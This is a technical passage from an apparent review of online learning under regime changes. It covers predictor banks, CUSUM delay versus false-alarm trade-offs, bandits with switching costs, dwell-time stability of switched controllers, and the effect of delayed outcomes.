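An intermediate design keeps several copies of one learner, each trained on a different length of recent history, and picks the one with the lowest error on held-out data. This works without anyone defining the regimes. A longer history averages out more noise but includes more data from before the last change.

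Suppose the regime in the running example changed ten steps ago, and a learner estimates the offset by averaging the last $k$ outcomes. The noise adds $1/k$ to the expected squared error. If $k$ exceeds ten, the older outcomes also bias the estimate towards the previous regime's offset by $d(k-10)/k$.

| History used | Extra squared error, $d=2$ | Extra squared error, $d=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 0.20 | 0.20 |
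| 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 20 steps | 1.05 | 0.06 |
| 100 steps | 3.25 | 0.04 |

After a large change, a predictor does best when trained only on data from after the change, but after a small one, older data are worth keeping because they reduce the error from noise more than they increase the error from bias. Neither the size nor the time of the change is known, so the learner needs several copies of the predictor, each trained on a different length of history.

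Baby, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Online Distribution Shifts in Deep Learning*, built a method of this kind that works with any learner, including neural networks. It divides the run into intervals of many lengths, adds a second set offset by half an interval, and trains one copy of the learner on each interval. The number of copies in use at any time grows only with the logarithm of the run's length. Baby and colleagues prove that after a change, at least one active copy has trained only on data from the new distribution, and on at least a quarter of the data since the change.

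The method then estimates each copy's accuracy on held-out data. It starts with data from the most recent round and keeps doubling the period as long as the longer and shorter periods give the same accuracy, within sampling error. It combines the copies in proportion to their estimated accuracy, and uses the combination if it scores higher than the best copy alone.

Baby and colleagues tested the method with five learning algorithms on satellite images, news headlines and titles of scientific papers, using data that changed over the years. It improved average accuracy in all 15 cases, by 0.13 to 3.24 percentage points. An earlier scheme for the same purpose lowered accuracy in 12 of them, by up to 6.16 points. The gains are modest, and the method uses several times the computation of a single learner. It can also lose accuracy just after an abrupt change, when its estimates still describe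 the old distribution. Once an interval ends, the method stops using that interval's copy, so unlike the forecasters that mix past posteriors, it has no specialised predictor to reuse when an earlier distribution returns.

Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, extend the choice to the type of model. Ignoring constants, they bound a model's excess error when it has learned from the last $k$ periods by

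$$\underbrace{\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\mathcal E_t(f)}_{\text{model too simple}}+\underbrace{r_k(\mathcal F)+\frac{1}{n_k}}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{\max_{t-k\le\tau<t}\mathrm{TV}(P_\tau,P_t)}_{\text{staleness}} .$$

Here $\mathcal E_t(f)$ is the excess error of model $f$ at time $t$, $\mathcal F$ is the set of models available to the learner, and $n_k$ is the number of observations. The term $r_k(\mathcal F)$ is larger for more flexible models and shrinks as data accumulate. TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. A flexible model needs a longer history to control its noise, so it takes in more stale data. In their example with slow drift of 0.0001 per step, the best history is on the order of 100 steps for a linear model and 250 for a flexible one. They also prove that no learning method can avoid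 the staleness term in the worst case.

Their selection method, ATOMS, trains linear models and random forests on histories of different lengths, starting at one month, and compares them in pairs on held-out days. For each pair, it chooses how far back to look, treating older data as stale if including it changes the comparison by more than noise can explain. They applied it to the returns of 17 US industries from 1990 to 2016. The table gives the average $R^2$, the proportional reduction in squared error relative to always forecasting zero. The fixed-period rules choose among the same kinds of candidates.

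| Method | Whole period | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Compare on the last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Compare on the last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| Compare on all past data | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Two-regime switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

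The best fixed period was different in each recession, and ATOMS matched or beat every fixed period without being given the best one in advance. Its lead over the best fixed period was clear in 1990 but only 0.002 in the other two recessions. The switching model fits a linear formula with 129 predictors for each of two hidden regimes. It had less than three years of data before the 1990 recession, so its failure shows how hard it is to learn regimes and predictors together from a short record, but is weak evidence against a bank whose members have already been trained.

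### A fair comparison

None of these experiments gives the bank and the single adapted predictor the same resources while controlling how often regimes return. Nie and colleagues' series never change group, ReservoirTTA stores several models while ROID stores one, and Baby and colleagues compare many copies with a single learner.

A decisive experiment would train the single model and the bank on the same archive of data, covering, say, ten regimes, with equal total parameters, training steps and computation per forecast. If the bank runs all ten members at every step, each could be only a tenth of the single model's size. The experiment should compare a frozen pooled model, one that takes recent outcomes as input, one that keeps updating with protection against forgetting, and a bank with a simple selector such as fixed share. Given the humanoid results, it should also include a second bank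 whose members are each fine-tuned from the pooled model.

The test stream would then vary how long each regime lasts separately from how long it stays away before returning. Short regimes hurt the selector, which has less time to make up the loss from each switch. Long absences hurt the updating model, which has more time to forget, but should not affect a bank of fixed predictors. The experimenters should also run every condition twice, once with the regime visible in the inputs and once with it hidden, because LCPO and gates depend on that information.

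The evaluation should report the error at each step after a change, because an average over the whole stream can hide a slow recovery. If the updating model recovered as fast as the bank after a regime's longest absences, forgetting would no longer be a reason to keep separate predictors. If it recovered more slowly as absences lengthened, the results would show how long a regime must be absent before it is worth storing a predictor for it.

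## What a wrong or late switch costs

A selector that uses one predictor at a time can incur extra loss in three ways. After a regime change, it keeps using the old predictor until it has enough evidence to switch. In a stable period, a run of misleading outcomes can make it switch to the wrong predictor, which it then uses until it switches back. In some systems, switching itself also adds a loss, however good the new predictor is. Requiring more evidence before each switch makes false alarms and switching losses less frequent but lengthens the delay after a real change.

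### Delay against false alarms

In the CUSUM test, a single threshold $h$ controls both delay and false alarms. In the running example, each step after a change adds $d^2/2$ nats of evidence on average, so the total reaches $h$ after about $2h/d^2$ steps. Each of those steps adds $d^2$ to the squared error, so a late switch adds about $2h$ in total, whatever the gap between the predictors. With $h=9.2$, the delay is 4.6 steps at $d=2$ and 74 steps at $d=0.5$, and the added error is 18.4 in both cases.

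While regime A lasts, a CUSUM test with threshold $h$ runs for at least $e^h$ steps on average before a false alarm. Under A, the ratio $p(y\mid B)/p(y\mid A)$ averages exactly 1, because weighting it by $p(y\mid A)$ leaves $p(y\mid B)$, which sums to 1 over all outcomes. A product of such ratios over several independent steps also averages 1. Let $R_n$ be the sum, over every possible starting step up to $n$, of the product of the ratios from that step to step $n$. It has $n$ terms, so it averages $n$. Its largest term is $e^{S_n}$ whenever the CUSUM total $S_n$ is positive, so $R_n$ is at least $e^h$ when the alarm goes off. By the optional stopping theorem, the average number of steps before the alarm equals the average of $R_n$ at the alarm, so it is also at least $e^h$. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) applies this argument to a related test that raises its alarm when $R_n$ itself crosses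 a threshold.

After a false alarm the selector runs the test in the other direction, so the mistake also adds about $2h$. If regimes last $L$ steps, the average extra loss per step is about

$$\frac{2h}{L}+2h\,e^{-h}.$$

The table gives the result for $d=2$ and regimes of 1,000 steps.

| Threshold $h$ (nats) | Delay (steps) | Steps between false alarms, at least | Loss per step from delay | Loss per step from false alarms | Total |
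|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 1.2 | 10 | 0.005 | 0.461 | 0.47 |
| 4.6 | 2.3 | 100 | 0.009 | 0.092 | 0.10 |
| 6.9 | 3.5 | 1,000 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.03 |
| 9.2 | 4.6 | 10,000 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| 13.8 | 6.9 | 1,000,000 | 0.028 | 0.000 | 0.03 |

Raising the threshold from 4.6 to 9.2 doubles the delay but makes false alarms a hundred times rarer, and the total loss from the two falls from about 0.10 to about 0.02. The best threshold solves $(h-1)e^{-h}=1/L$, which gives 6.3 for regimes of 100 steps, 9.0 for 1,000 and 11.6 for 10,000. Because the best threshold grows only with the logarithm of the regime length, a rough estimate of that length is enough.

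Every test for a change trades detection delay against false alarms. *Numerical Comparison of Cusum and Shiryaev-Roberts Procedures for Detecting Changes in Distributions* (2009) cites a 1986 proof by Moustakides that CUSUM has the shortest worst-case delay of all tests with at least a given average time between false alarms. The worst case is taken over both the time of the change and the outcomes before it. If the rate of regime changes is known, a selector can instead use Shiryaev's test, which tracks the probability that a change has already happened. Its update is fixed share, except that weight moves only from "no change yet" to "changed". This test minimises the average delay plus a fixed penalty for a false alarm.

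The figures in the table are approximate because the delay formula ignores how far the last step carries the total past the threshold, and $e^h$ is only a lower bound on the time between false alarms. A standard correction for the overshoot gives delays of 3.0 and 5.3 steps for thresholds of 4.6 and 9.2, and roughly 500 and 51,000 steps between false alarms. The totals are then about 0.035 and 0.021, so the higher threshold is still better, but by much less than in the table. Simulations of Shiryaev's test in *Quickest Change Detection* show a similar error. With $d=1$, a 1% chance of a change at each step and a threshold of 4.6, the simple formula gives a delay of 9.0 steps, while the simulated average was 13.9. The calculation also assumes that regimes last much longer than the delay, that there is only one alternative regime, and that both predictors' error distributions are known.

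### Change detection in reinforcement learning

An agent that learns while it acts also has to learn the models that the test compares. RL-CD, which creates a new model when all its existing ones predict badly, relied on a quality threshold that gave no guarantee about false alarms. Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2021), in *Minimum-Delay Adaptation in Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, replaced it with CUSUM and extended the idea to continuous states. For each regime, their method, MBCD, keeps a group of neural networks that predicts the next state and reward as a Gaussian distribution, together with a policy trained for that regime. After each step it does the following:

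1. For every stored regime, it adds to a running total the log-likelihood ratio of that regime's model to the current one, with a floor at zero.
2. It keeps one more total for an unknown regime, represented by an imaginary model that misses every outcome by a fixed number $m$ of standard deviations.
3. If any total passes the threshold, it switches to the regime with the largest total and resets them all. If the unknown regime leads, it creates a new model and starts the new policy as a copy of the current one.

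With a single output, a step on which the current model misses by $z$ standard deviations adds $(z^2-m^2)/2$ to the unknown regime's total, so the total keeps growing only if the model keeps missing by more than $m$. Like other tests on one model's error, this test also reacts to noise. If $m=1.5$ and the standard deviation of the noise doubles, $z^2$ averages 4 and the total grows by about 0.9 nats per step until the model learns the new spread.

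Alegre and colleagues set the threshold at 100 nats, which with exact models would allow at most one false alarm in about $10^{43}$ steps. In the running example with $d=2$, the same threshold would delay every switch by 50 steps and add 200 to the loss. Their regimes must have been much easier to tell apart. In one test on a simulated running robot, conditions changed every 25 steps, yet after initial training MBCD came close to an oracle that had the optimal policy for every regime and switched without delay. Crossing 100 nats within a fraction of those 25 steps requires evidence averaging well over 4 nats per step.

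In a longer run, the robot faced a headwind, a faulty joint and a new target speed. MBCD did no better than a single adapting model when these regimes first appeared, and outperformed it only when they returned. It never distinguished the headwind from normal conditions, because the wind hardly altered the robot's motion and one policy did well in both. The guarantees assume known distributions, so in each new regime MBCD computes no totals until its networks roughly agree.

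In later experiments by Hamadanian and colleagues, MBCD's detector found 34 changes in one smoothly varying context. A false-alarm rate means little when the data contain no clear boundaries, because there is no correct number of alarms to compare it with.

Theorists have mostly studied agents that restart from scratch whenever an alarm signals a change. The leading method, MASTER, came with a near-optimal regret bound that did not require knowing how often the environment changes. In *DARLING*, Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2026) found an error in the bound's proof that they could not repair. They calculated that MASTER's alarm could not go off in fewer than about $10^{19}$ episodes, even in their simplest test settings. They also proved that with $N$ abrupt changes in $T$ episodes, regret must grow at least as fast as $\sqrt{NT}$, so four times as many changes double this minimum rate.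 Their method matches the rate up to logarithmic factors if the changes are far enough apart and the agent can reach the states where they occur.

At regular intervals, DARLING takes random actions for a whole episode and uses the results only to test whether rewards or state transitions have changed. It needs these episodes for the same reason a bandit selector has to explore. A restart also discards the old policy, so DARLING can't reuse it if the earlier regime returns.

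### A charge for each switch

Switching may carry a penalty that doesn't depend on which predictor is right. *Optimal Bandits with Switching Costs* (Gan, 2026) gives the example of a small server near the users that can store only a few prediction models and has to download any other from the cloud. An investor who changes advisers may owe fees for ending the old contract.

If the selector can run a CUSUM test, adding a fixed loss for each switch changes the best threshold surprisingly little. Suppose that each switch in the running example adds a loss of 100, more than five times the loss from a late switch. A real change requires one switch, and a false alarm requires two because the selector has to switch back. For regimes of 1,000 steps, the best threshold rises only from 9.0 to 11.6. The added loss matters more for deciding which regimes are long enough to justify a switch, since at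 $d=2$ the new predictor takes 25 steps to recover it.

Without assumptions about the regimes, the damage depends on the feedback. Under full feedback, regret against the best single predictor can still grow only as $\sqrt T$ when each switch carries a charge. The Shrinking Dartboard, one algorithm that achieves this, keeps its current predictor $i$ with probability $e^{-\eta\ell_{i,t}}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\ell_{i,t}$ is the predictor's loss at step $t$. Otherwise, it draws a new predictor in proportion to the updated exponential weights. The probability of using each predictor therefore always equals its normalised exponential weight. Because losses lie between 0 and 1, the algorithm redraws on at most a fraction $\eta$ of the steps on average. With ten predictors, 10,000 steps and a charge of 1 per switch, the bound on expected regret plus switching charges is 322 for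 the best $\eta$, compared with 107 when switches are free.

Under bandit feedback, if each switch adds one unit of loss, regret has to grow roughly as $T^{2/3}$. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013) explains that the selector can find out which of two predictors is better only by switching between them. Suppose both losses move together unpredictably, with one always lower by $\epsilon$. A selector that stays with one predictor sees the common movement but cannot tell whether that predictor has the lower loss. Only the change in loss at a switch helps identify the better predictor, and the common movement partly hides that change, so the selector needs about $1/\epsilon^2$ switches. It either accepts the loss from those switches or risks losing $\epsilon$ on each of $T$ steps. At $\epsilon=T^{-1/3}$, both options give a loss of $T^{2/3}$. Over a million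 steps that is 10,000, whereas $\sqrt T$ is 1,000.

The proof needs a common movement that stays within bounds and still hides the difference. The selector could average away independent noise without switching, and an ordinary random walk would drift out of the allowed range. *Bandits with Switching Costs* instead uses a walk in which the value at step $t$ is the value at an earlier step plus fresh noise. Changing the last 1 in the binary form of $t$ to 0 gives the earlier step, so step 180 builds on step 176. Each value then contains at most about $\log_2 T$ pieces of noise, and no single switch reveals much. The paper also proves that any rule with regret of order $\sqrt T$ before switching costs are added, such as Exp3, must on some loss sequences make a number of switches proportional to $T$, up to logarithmic factors.

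A simple remedy is to keep each predictor for a block of steps and treat the block as one round of an ordinary bandit problem. With N = 10 predictors and T = 10,000 steps, blocks of ten steps balance the two losses at about 1,000 each, ignoring constants. Gan proved that an algorithm can improve on this by a factor of order $\log^{2/3}(T/N)$, about 3.6 here, and that no algorithm can do better by more than a constant factor. His algorithm switches at random times inside each block and compares the losses before and after the switch over windows of 1, 2, 4 and more steps. The steps nearest the switch count most, because movement common to all the losses has had the least time to hide the difference between predictors.

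Sometimes the options have switching costs of their own. In a *metrical task system*, every state has a cost that varies over time, and moving between states costs the distance between them. Deciding how many servers to keep running in a data centre is one example. Cosa and Elias (2025), in *Learning-Augmented Algorithms for MTS with Bandit Access to Multiple Predictors*, consider a user who has several heuristics, each perhaps suited to a different type of input, and can query only one per step. A heuristic's cost includes the move from its own previous state, so the user has to query it on two consecutive steps to learn that cost. Cosa and Elias achieve a regret of order $\mathrm{OPT}^{2/3}$, where OPT is the total cost of the best heuristic, and they adapt the random-walk construction above to prove that this rate is the best possible. If the best heuristic has a total cost of a million,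 the regret is on the order of 10,000, or 1%.

### Switching between stable controllers

When the chosen predictor or controller drives a machine, each switch also affects the state from which the next controller starts. Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, in *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, review the theory of such systems. A small example shows how two controllers that are each stable can make the whole unstable. Suppose that a machine has two deviations from its target, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and that the two controllers change them at each step according to

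$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both controllers halve both deviations, but controller 1 also adds twice the old $x_2$ to $x_1$, and controller 2 adds twice the old $x_1$ to $x_2$. Starting from $(0,1)$, controller 1 alone produces $(2,\,0.5)$, $(2,\,0.25)$ and $(1.5,\,0.13)$, after which the deviations shrink towards zero. Alternating the controllers at every step produces $(2,\,0.5)$, $(1,\,4.3)$, $(9,\,2.1)$ and $(4.5,\,19.1)$, and the deviations keep growing by a factor of about 4.5 every two steps. They grow because each controller enlarges one deviation before shrinking it, and each switch brings in the controller that adds twice the enlarged deviation to the other one.

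A minimum dwell time prevents this by keeping each controller in place until it has undone the growth it initially causes. Over $n$ steps, either controller can multiply the overall size of the deviation by at most $(2n+\sqrt{4n^2+1})/2^n$. This factor is 0.63 for $n=5$ and smaller for larger $n$, so a minimum dwell time of five steps keeps the machine stable under any pattern of switches. Four steps are slightly too few, because switching every four steps makes the deviation grow by about 0.8% every eight steps.

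The forced wait also increases the loss from a false alarm. In the running example with $d=2$, a dwell time of 20 steps raises that loss from about 18 to 80. In nonlinear systems, the state may run off to infinity before the rule allows a switch away from the wrong controller. Hespanha and Morse therefore relaxed the rule in *Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*. They allow a few switches in quick succession as long as the average interval is long enough, and proved that for stable linear systems some average interval always suffices. That average may have to be longer than the fixed minimum. Della Rossa and Tanwani (2025) constructed a system that is stable under a given fixed dwell time but not under the same average dwell time, in *Converse Lyapunov Results for Stability of Switched Systems with Average Dwell-Time*.

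Hysteresis with a factor of $1+\delta$ between the error indices limits the average rate of switching without imposing a fixed wait. For $m$ candidate models whose error indices fade at a rate $r$, Hespanha and Morse obtained an average interval between switches of at least $\ln(1+\delta)/(rm)$, even with noise and disturbances. With two models and $r=0.1$, this bound is 2.0 units of time for $\delta=0.5$ and 5 units for $\delta=1.7$. The bound shrinks as models are added, so keeping it the same requires a larger $\delta$ or slower fading. *Robust output stabilization* (2009) describes another advantage of hysteresis when each controller suits a particular range of outputs. A hysteresis rule keeps the intended controller active in each range, whereas during a dwell time the output can move into another controller's range.

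None of this applies to pure forecasting, where the choice of predictor does not affect the next outcome.

### When an average is safer than a switch

A weighted average never commits to one predictor, so a run of misleading outcomes moves some weight in the wrong direction but doesn't cause a false alarm. Whether this is safer depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss is *convex*, meaning that a straight line between any two points on its curve never passes below the curve, the loss of an average forecast is never greater than the average of the forecasts' losses. Squared error is convex. In the running example with $d=2$, a weight of 20% on the wrong predictor adds 0.16 to the squared error at each step, while a false alarm adds 4. For forecasts scored in this way, averaging is safer whenever the evidence is weak. However, it needs every predictor to be available, so it doesn't work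 on a server that has to download its models.

Losses often have several separate low points across the possible actions, as with the two controllers that steer opposite ways around an obstacle. Suppose the loss is $(a^2-1)^2$, where $a$ is the car's sideways movement in metres. Moving one metre to either side has zero loss, so a selector could pick either controller at random. But averaging the two actions equally sends the car straight on, with a loss of 1, the highest of any weighted average of the two.

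Averaging can also destabilise a machine that either controller alone would stabilise. If commands act on the machine linearly, equal weights on the two controllers above produce the average of their matrices,

$$\tfrac12(A_1+A_2)=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&1\\1&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two equal deviations then grow by 50% per step. The mixture is stable only if one controller has more than about 93% of the weight. After a regime change, fixed share with $\alpha=0.01$ and evidence of 2 nats per step moves the weights through the unstable range in about three steps, which limits the growth. If the weights stayed in that range, the machine would diverge.

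Rapid switching approximates averaging, so it does not solve this problem. Shorten and colleagues state that, in continuous time, a system that switches freely can get arbitrarily close to any state that mixtures of its dynamics could reach. For example, a car that alternates quickly between steering left and steering right drives roughly straight.

*An Adaptive Deep RL Method for Non-Stationary Environments with Piecewise Stable Context* (2022) argues that when the regime changes midway through an episode, methods that assume a single regime per episode may infer an average of the hidden regimes, and the learned policy then cannot act correctly. Alegre and colleagues compared MBCD with meta-learning, which trains one starting model to adapt quickly to many regimes, in mazes where the walls or the target moved. Meta-learning did worse, which they attribute to its averaging the features of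 mazes with different structures.

A selector can avoid averaging actions by computing each action's expected loss under the responsibilities and taking the action with the lowest. Suppose the left side of the obstacle is clear in regime A and the right side in regime B, and that choosing the blocked side has a loss of 5 and stopping a loss of 1. If regime A has a responsibility of 60%, the expected loss is 2 for steering left, 3 for steering right and 1 for stopping, so the car should stop, although neither controller would have output that action. Steering left becomes the best action once the responsibility of regime A exceeds 80%.

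## Rapid shifts, ambiguous regimes and regimes missing from the bank

A selector that learns from errors works well when regimes last longer than its detection delay, the predictors differ clearly, outcomes arrive promptly and the bank has a predictor for the active regime. One of these conditions often fails in real data, and the best remedy depends on which one.

### Changes that come too fast

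Guarantees on switching regret become empty once the number of changes grows in proportion to time. Lu and Zhang give a bound with explicit constants for losses between 0 and 1. With $N$ predictors, $T$ steps, $S$ segments and the best learning rate, it is

$$R\le 2\sqrt{ST\ln(NT/S)}+S .$$

If every regime lasts $L$ steps, then $S=T/L$, and the bound per step is

$$\frac RT\le 2\sqrt{\frac{\ln(NL)}{L}}+\frac1L .$$

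The bound on average regret no longer depends on the length of the run. For ten predictors, it is 0.07 per step with regimes of 10,000 steps, 0.19 with 1,000 and 0.54 with 100. With regimes shorter than about 24 steps, it exceeds 1, the largest loss possible on any step, so it would hold even for a selector that always chose the worst predictor. Lu and Zhang note that no method can improve the rate in general.

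Rapid shifts are harder to handle with bandit feedback. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Nonstationary Bandit Learning* (2023) constructs a problem from independent blocks of $n$ rounds, each with its own best option. With $k$ options, each block adds regret of order $\sqrt{nk}$, so total regret grows linearly with time. For ten options and blocks of 100 rounds, regret is about 0.32 per round, ignoring constants.

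These are worst cases, and the running example is less severe. With $d=2$, fixed share with $\alpha=0.01$ adds about 9 to the squared error at each change, while always forecasting halfway between A and B adds 1 per step. The halfway forecast is therefore better when regimes last fewer than about nine steps. Raising $\alpha$ to $1/2$ closes the gap, because the two weights are then equal at every step and fixed share becomes the halfway forecast. When the loss is convex and shifts are rapid and unpredictable, it is thus best to average more and switch less. If the shifts follow a pattern, a gate with calendar features as input or a Markov chain that encodes the usual order of regimes can still predict them.

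Some changes in the data don't matter because they leave the best predictor the same. *A New Look at Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Stochastic Bandits* (Abbasi-Yadkori, György and Lazić, 2022) presents a bandit method whose regret depends on how often the best option changes, not on how often the rewards change. If the noise level in the running example changed every few steps while predictor A remained the better one, such a method would have no change of best predictor to track.

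A learner without a bank faces a similar limit, because it must estimate each regime from scratch. In *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026) study a learner that forecasts the mean of noisy data when that mean jumps at unknown times. They prove that over $T$ steps with $S$ jumps and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the total squared error is at least of order $\sigma^2S\ln(T/S)$. This bound is small compared with $T$ when jumps are rare, and proportional to $T$ when regimes have a fixed length. In a simulation with up to 25,000 steps, where the shortest regimes lasted about ten steps, their method's error grew almost in proportion to the length of the run.

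Gafni and colleagues also show how missing one change makes the next harder to detect. Suppose the mean is 0 for 20 steps, 1 for 20 steps and then 0 again. A learner that misses the first jump compares new data with an average of 0.5, so the return to 0 looks like a shift of 0.5 instead of 1. Evidence grows with the square of the shift, so each new outcome provides a quarter of the evidence it should. Their method compares the averages before and after every possible change point since its last restart, using a threshold that rises slowly with time. They prove that the evidence lost to missed changes grows at most logarithmically, because a change can go unnoticed only if the evidence for it was weak. They conclude that a learner should not try to detect every change, since missing a small or brief one adds little error. Missed changes do not contaminate predictors that stay fixed after training.

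In *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (October 2026) measured how much detection helps as changes become more frequent. Their method takes any standard bandit algorithm, interrupts it at intervals to play test actions, and restarts it when a detector finds a change in the rewards. They ran it for 50,000 rounds with about 9, 76 or 660 changes on average, so the typical regime lasted 5,700, 660 or 76 rounds. It outperformed existing methods across nine kinds of bandit problem. Its advantage was largest with long regimes and narrowed as changes became more frequent, because the detector missed more of them, though it persisted.

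The delays explain the narrowing. In a separate test where the detector saw only the results of the test actions, it found an average of 5.1 out of 9.3 changes, with a mean delay of 1,624 rounds, about 20 times the length of a typical regime in the fastest setting. The main experiments avoided some of this delay by also monitoring the bandit algorithm's ordinary choices. When Gerogiannis and colleagues concentrated the test actions where evidence of a change was building up, the detector found 6.3 changes with a mean delay of 1,030 rounds, but the regret was almost the same (3,083 compared with 3,055). Better detection lowered the regret only in longer runs, by 13% over a million rounds.

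This method's guarantee requires each regime to last several full cycles of test actions. With ten test actions, 50,000 rounds and the schedule in the proof, the first cycle would take about 166,000 rounds, so the guarantee does not cover these experiments. Like DARLING, the method must also relearn a familiar regime each time it returns.

### Regimes that look alike

A smaller gap between the predictors lengthens the detection delay but, as the CUSUM calculation showed, leaves the total added error unchanged. With a threshold of 4.6 nats, the delay is about 37 steps at $d=0.5$ and 2.3 steps at $d=2$, and the late switch adds about 9.2 to the total error in both cases.

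When the selector tests an error other than the loss that matters, a late switch adds more loss as the models' forecasts become more similar. Suppose a machine has two controllers, each paired with a model of its regime, and running the wrong controller adds a loss of 4 per step however similar the forecasts are. A late switch then adds a total of about 9 if the forecasts differ by 2, and 147 if they differ by 0.5. If the goal changes but the models forecast the same motion, the selector never switches, as happened with MMRL on the pendulum. The best remedy is better evidence, which can come from testing an error closer to the real loss or from taking an action for which the forecasts differ, as the shop did by ordering more stock.

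A regime can also end before a detector has enough evidence to react. If regimes with $d=0.5$ last 20 steps, a detector that needs 37 steps seldom reacts in time, and when it does, the next regime may already have begun. A selector that always stayed with predictor A would add 5 in every B regime, or 2.5 per regime on average, while the halfway forecast adds 1.25. A selector that switches late therefore gains nothing from having a bank, although the amounts are small. The worst regimes for a given detector end just as it is about to react, which happens at a gap of about 0.3 for regimes of 100 steps and a threshold of 4.6. Gafni and colleagues built a test on the same principle, with jumps just large enough for their method to detect late, and the method's error rose noticeably.

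When no predictor stands out, the selector can report several. Li and Zheng (2025), in *Online Conformal Model Selection for Nonstationary Time Series*, maintain a set of candidate models that should contain the next step's best model at a chosen rate, such as 80% of the time. *Conformal* methods reach such a rate by adjusting their own strictness according to how often they have recently failed. Each update works as follows:

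1. The method scores every model on the newest outcome and notes whether the best one was in the previous set.
2. It raises a penalty on misses by 320 after a miss and lowers it by 80 after a success, so four successes cancel one miss.
3. A statistical test compares the models' past losses and drops those that are clearly worse. The test is stricter about dropping models when the penalty is high.
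4. If the penalty reaches 2,000, the set includes every model.

The share of misses over $T$ steps then differs from the 20% target by at most $6/T$, with no assumption about how the data change. In tests on the oil temperature of an electricity transformer and on a stock-market volatility index, with ten models for each series, the miss rate stayed close to 20%. The standard version of the test, which does not adjust its strictness, eventually kept all ten models on both series. Li and Zheng also tracked the smallest set from the last 20 steps, which often held a single model. On the volatility series, that model was first a recurrent neural network, then a simple linear model, and then a Transformer for most of the period.

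Even a method that listed all ten models on four steps out of five and none on the fifth would meet the guarantee. The guarantee also does not cover the smallest recent set. The best model on the next step is often not the one suited to the regime. At $d=0.5$, the wrong predictor has the smaller error on 40% of steps, so even a method that always identified the regime correctly would have to list both predictors about half the time to include the better one on 80% of steps. A large set is still useful as a warning not to switch yet, and for convex losses the selector can average its members' predictions. An update with ten models took 25.6 seconds on a server with 128 processor cores, so the method suits daily forecasts better than control.

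### Outcomes that arrive late

Forecasting $H$ steps ahead adds $H$ steps to every detection delay. If the regime determines how today's input relates to the later outcome, the first informative error arrives $H$ steps late. If the regime affects the outcome directly, the error appears immediately, but the selector has already issued the next $H$ forecasts with the old predictor. In either case, the total delay in the running example is $H+2h/d^2$, and the added squared error is $Hd^2+2h$. The table uses $h=4.6$.

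| Outcomes late by | Delay, $d=0.5$ | Added error, $d=0.5$ | Delay, $d=2$ | Added error, $d=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 37 | 9 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 24 steps | 61 | 15 | 26 | 105 |
| 96 steps | 133 | 33 | 98 | 393 |

When outcomes arrive late, a large gap between regimes causes much more error than a small one, because the selector can no longer benefit from the regimes being easy to tell apart. Regular alternation is even worse. If regimes A and B alternate every 24 steps and outcomes arrive 24 steps late, the latest evidence always comes from the other regime, and the selector uses the wrong predictor on nearly every step. A forecast halfway between the two predictors' forecasts would add a quarter as much error.

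In theory, delay and change compound each other. Wan, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Non-stationary Delayed Online Convex Optimization*, prove a regret bound of order $\sqrt{DT(P+1)}$ over $T$ rounds, where $D$ is the average delay and $P$ is the total distance that the comparator moves. Delay does more harm in control, where earlier actions affect later losses. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2021), in *Online Optimization with Feedback Delay and Nonlinear Switching Cost*, bound the ratio of a learner's total cost to the lowest possible in hindsight. When feedback is $k$ rounds late, the bound is of order $L^{2k}$, where $L$ measures how sharply the switching cost responds to the learner's actions. At $L=2$, each extra round of delay multiplies the bound by four, and they prove that this dependence on delay is unavoidable.

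Zhao and Shen tested three models on five datasets at three horizons. Updating after the realistic wait instead of immediately raised the squared error by 107% on average, and usually by more at longer horizons. Part of that increase comes from the leak described earlier. The increase varied widely. For PatchTST, it was 1% to 3% on individual customers' electricity consumption and 35% to 130% on weather measurements.

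When outcomes arrive late, the most effective remedy is to use the current input, which is always available. *Unmix Drift* and its predecessor, Zhao and Shen's PROCEED, compare the current input with the latest example whose outcome is known and adjust a single model's weights according to the difference. In the *Unmix Drift* tests, one of these two methods had the lowest squared error in 37 of 45 settings, and OneNet was best in three. Neither *Unmix Drift* nor PROCEED keeps a bank of predictors, but the result suggests that a gate using the current input becomes more valuable as outcomes arrive later.

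Weighting by errors can still work if regimes change slowly compared with the delay. *Online Learning with Optimism and Delay* (2021) tested three learners that combined six weather models to forecast conditions several weeks ahead, 26 times a year. The outcome of each forecast became known only after two or three more had been issued, and the learners could use guesses for the missing losses. In several years between 2011 and 2020, all three learners clearly outperformed the best single model.

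Training a forecaster that predicts 24 values at once usually requires all 24 outcomes, but a selector over a bank of fixed predictors can score the first value of each forecast after one step. This removes much of the wait for evidence if short-range errors distinguish the regimes, although it cannot correct forecasts already issued.

### Regimes missing from the bank

Suppose predictor A forecasts 20 and predictor B forecasts 22, but a new regime produces an outcome of 30. The squared errors are 100 and 64, which gives 18 nats of evidence for B, or odds of about 66 million to one, even though B is wrong by eight standard deviations. Responsibilities and weights measure only how the predictors compare, and they always sum to one, so some predictor is favoured even when all of them are bad. Li and Zheng's sets have the same limitation, because they are designed to identify the best model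 on the list.

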